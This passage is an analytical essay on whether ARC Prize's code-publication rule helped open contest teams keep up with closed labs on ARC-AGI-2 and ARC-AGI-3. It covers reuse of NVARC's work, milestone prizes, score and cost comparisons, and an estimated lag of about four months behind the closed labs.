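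In a conference talk, *ARC-AGI a secret sauce for reasoning LLMs?*, Giotto.ai's chief technology officer, Matteo Caorsi, listed elements of the company's contest entry: test-time training, a scoring method based on symmetry, and extra training data produced with automata, which are simple rule-following programs. The press release mentions a technical report on how the company came to lead the contest. To win a prize, Giotto.ai would have had to release its code as well.

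## Whether published methods were reused and kept up with closed labs

Contest teams have reused a good deal of one another's published work, and in November 2026 the best of them were roughly four months behind the closed labs on ARC-AGI-2. Both facts fit the founders' argument for sharing. The publication rule's contribution is much less clear, because many leading entries also ran on models that large companies had chosen to release.

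### How teams used each other's work

The best-documented case of reuse is NVARC, the team that won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. NVIDIA presents the winning program as its own. According to ARC Prize's technical report, NVARC started from the ARChitects' winning 2024 entry and relied heavily on artificial training data.

ARC Prize (2025) also credits NVARC with using parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had already released. This network has only 7 million parameters. It produces an initial answer and then revises it up to 16 times, updating internal working values before each revision. On its own, it solved about 8% of ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won that year's $50,000 paper prize.

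NVARC overtook the ARChitects, who came second, by improving the method the ARChitects had published in 2024. The founders wanted teams to build on each other's work this way, but it also gives a leading team a reason to fear publishing. The ARChitects had benefited from sharing too, since they trained a model partly on Cornell's public ARC-Heavy puzzles. That model was unpublished, which shows that one team can use open data to gain an advantage it doesn't share.

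Others then built on NVARC. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes training NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model for ten more hours on a single graphics card, using puzzles whose answers were already public. Across 22 runs, the resulting models averaged 31.72% on the semi-private set. Case and Danger combined NVARC's program with AlexNot, their solver that uses no neural network. AlexNot processed all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which left NVARC most of the allotted time. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

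Some of the apparent gain over 24.03% may come from the different puzzles, since the leading 2025 teams scored lower on the private set than on the leaderboard. Even so, both projects could start from the previous year's best entry, as Knoop had hoped.

Some borrowing had little to do with the rule. Greenblatt published a program-writing method without prize money, and others reused it. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes how Julien Pourcel and colleagues extended it by training open models on programs that had worked. Their paper won second prize in 2025.

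Reuse of earlier methods is harder to trace in the 2026 results. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 91.25%. Neither the news site Paktechstan nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains what Chen's program took from earlier entries.

### Paying teams to publish during the contest

A winner's code normally comes out after entries close, too late for rivals to use that year. In 2026 the organisers tried to get code published sooner by offering two milestone prizes for the best open-source entries as of 30 June and 30 September. These prizes applied only to ARC-AGI-3, in which a program has to work out the rules and goals of small video games without instructions.

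ARC Prize divided the first $37,500 among three entries and told everyone else that the fastest way to start was to copy a winner or an official template. The second- and third-placed entrants, Reki and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, had already built on the same official template, replacing its OpenAI model with Google's Gemma-4-31B. This shows that shared code is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the publication rule helps, because the organisers could provide templates without requiring anyone else to publish.

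Tufa Labs, which had acquired MindsAI, won first place in December with 72.56%. Its program, The Duck, has a language model write and run Python code to explore each game. Tufa Labs had published the program halfway through the contest. This didn't stop it from winning, although its final entry may have included improvements that rivals had not seen.

### o3 and the promise to keep the prize open

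On 20 December 2024, six months after the launch and two weeks after announcing the contest winners, ARC Prize announced on its blog a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3. The founders had promised to keep the prize open if someone solved the benchmark in secret, and they now had to decide how to honour that promise.

According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, an early version of o3 scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1. It did so on the semi-private puzzles, within the second leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit. With about 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%, which cost around $4,500 a puzzle. The best open entry, the ARChitects', had scored 53.5% on the private puzzles with one old graphics processor.

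The organisers kept a Grand Prize open, but only on ARC-AGI-2. After nobody won it in 2025, ARC Prize cited its earlier commitment and ran the contest again in 2026 to track progress towards "a fully open and reproducible solution". Case and Danger note that ARC-AGI-2 left out puzzles that brute force could solve, which was a good reason for the change. But the change also meant that an open team had to pass a harder test than o3 had.

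ARC Prize changed the Grand Prize in 2026, offering $275,000 for the best write-up of a solution and a separate $150,000 bonus for reaching 85%. Judges scored the write-ups on six criteria. According to Paktechstan's account of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, four teams passed 85% and shared the bonus, and all the winning solutions are open source.

### Open and closed scores on ARC-AGI-2

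The table compares contest entries with commercial models. The date for a contest entry is the day entries closed, and the date for a commercial model is when ARC Prize reported or listed its score. A dash means the published results give no cost.

| Date | System | Score | Puzzle set | Cost per puzzle | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | NVARC | 24.03% | private | $0.20 | offline, contest machines |
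| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | semi-private | $2.20 | online |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's program on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | semi-private | $31 | online |
| 3 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | semi-private | $15.72 | online |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | semi-private | – | online |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | semi-private | – | online |
| 2 November 2026 | Fields Model | 91.25% | private | – | offline, contest machines |
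| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | semi-private | – | online |

In December 2025, NVARC was well behind Claude Opus 4.5 on accuracy but cost one eleventh as much per puzzle. The comparison is slightly unfair to NVARC because the contest closed on 3 November, and Google and Anthropic released Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 later that month.

Poetiq, a startup, published a program that repeatedly improves and checks a commercial model's answers. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but people can use that combination only while Google offers the model. The advantage was brief, because GPT-5.2 Pro had matched that score at half the cost by 3 February 2026, according to figures in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). Land's program, which generates many candidate answers and then judges between them, scored 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle.

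### How many months behind

One way to estimate the lag is to find when a closed model first matched the best open entry. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on 9 July 2026, the earliest score there above Chen's 91.25%. Contest entries closed 116 days later, on 2 November, so the estimated lag is 3.8 months.

The lag is longer when measured at the 85% threshold. Claude Fable 5 passed 85% by 9 June, 4.8 months before the contest closed. Another closed model may have passed it earlier, since the software vendor IntuitionLabs lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% in February and GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% in March. If a model reached 85% soon after those results, the lag would be closer to eight months. IntuitionLabs also lists programs running on commercial models that had passed 95% by April, at least six months ahead of Chen, though it's unclear whether all of IntuitionLabs' scores come from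 comparable tests.

Four to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate for models on their own, with several sources of error:

- Chen may have reached 91.25% before the closing date, which would shorten the lag.
- Companies have their models for some time before they release them, which would lengthen it.
- The contest entries faced different hidden puzzles, without internet access and with much less computing power. The underlying methods may be closer to the closed labs' than the scores suggest.

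The estimate also applies only to these puzzles. A contest entry can specialise in them, while GPT-5.6 is a general model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The estimate does not imply that an open program running on contest hardware was four months from doing that.

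### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of setup

The comparison on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on how the organisers run the commercial models. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. With what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard setup, for $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for $19,000. OpenAI had complained in July that the standard setup understated its models' ability. The organisers replied that using a common setup without provider-specific settings made the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

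Tufa Labs scored 72.56%. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The comparison with the adapter score is arguably more relevant, since contestants can design their own software for managing a model's memory. The $700,000 ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize remained unclaimed.

### What the contest code adds to open models

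All three winners of the first milestone ran models that companies had already made available for download. Tufa Labs used Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, and the other two used Google's Gemma. For anyone worried about the spread of capable AI, those releases are probably a bigger concern than the contest code, and the publication rule doesn't affect them.

Among the winners, Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better underlying models and to letting the model see images of the game, and found that hand-built tools made its system perform worse. Another winner, Murad, had written a system for generating several possible moves and choosing between them, but it was switched off in his best run.

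On ARC-AGI-2, contestants seem to have added much more. ARC Prize lists Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, at 42.4% in August 2026, less than half of Chen's score. This comparison is rough, since Chen may have used a different model and the puzzle sets differed. Some entries relied less on company models. Paktechstan mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

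Published programs can also become more useful after release. Reki and Murad improved on the official template partly by putting a newer model into it, and Poetiq reported that its program gave Claude Opus 4.5 a boost similar to Gemini's. A critic of compulsory publication could reasonably argue that a program that looks harmless today might do much more with next year's open model.

It is less certain that these methods will be useful outside the puzzles. In December 2025, the organisers said that the programs they had seen for improving commercial models' answers were specific to one kind of task, though they thought general versions were possible. Case and Danger did adapt AlexNot to another task, and it rediscovered known equations in physics, biology and business from small amounts of noisy data. This scientific use is valuable and poses no obvious danger, but it shows that a method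 for solving grid puzzles can have other uses.

### Whether closed labs or attackers used the methods

There is good evidence that large companies paid attention to the benchmark. In 2024, ARC Prize heard from several large corporate labs that had started internal projects on it (ARC Prize, 2024). In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models.

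At least one closed model had also learned from ARC data. When the organisers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although their instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but could not tell whether Google had intended this. However, the puzzles have been public since 2019, so a model can learn the format from them even if its developer never used a winner's code.

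NVIDIA is the only large company that clearly used a winner's method, and NVARC published the result. The only evidence that closed labs did the same is that their reasoning models try an answer, check it and revise it, much as several contest programs do. The organisers expected companies to build more of this into their own products. The labs could have developed it independently, or they could have copied a winner's code, which the licence lets them do without crediting anyone.

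The organisers' account of the 2025 results does not mention any misuse of winning code, but this is very weak evidence that none occurred. People who download the code don't have to tell anyone what they do with it, and an attacker would have good reason to hide it. Chen's program had also been public for at most a few weeks when ARC Prize announced the 2026 results.

### Why the rule's own effect is hard to isolate

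The best open score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, but much else changed too. The number of teams grew from 1,455 to 8,466 across the two contests, and the number of papers from 90 to 708. First prize for the top ARC-AGI-2 score rose from $25,000 to $75,000, and Chen received about $450,000 in total. Companies also released stronger open-weight models.

Closed models also helped people build open entries. For instance, Case and Danger used Claude for code and research. If AI assistants made contestants much more productive, some of the open teams' progress was due to closed labs' models.

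The earlier ARC contests, which left code sharing to custom, are the closest comparison without the rule. The best score on the original private puzzles rose by about 13 percentage points between 2020 and the 2024 contest, and the best published entry then added about 20 points in five months. The timing is consistent with the founders' case, but the first contest with the rule also had far more prize money and publicity, and better models to build on. The rule also could not have given the ARChitects an earlier winner's code, since no one had yet published under it. Its effect on later contests would show up in cases like NVARC's, but NVIDIA's researchers might have managed without the ARChitects' code, because the MIT team had separately published a detailed study of test-time training.
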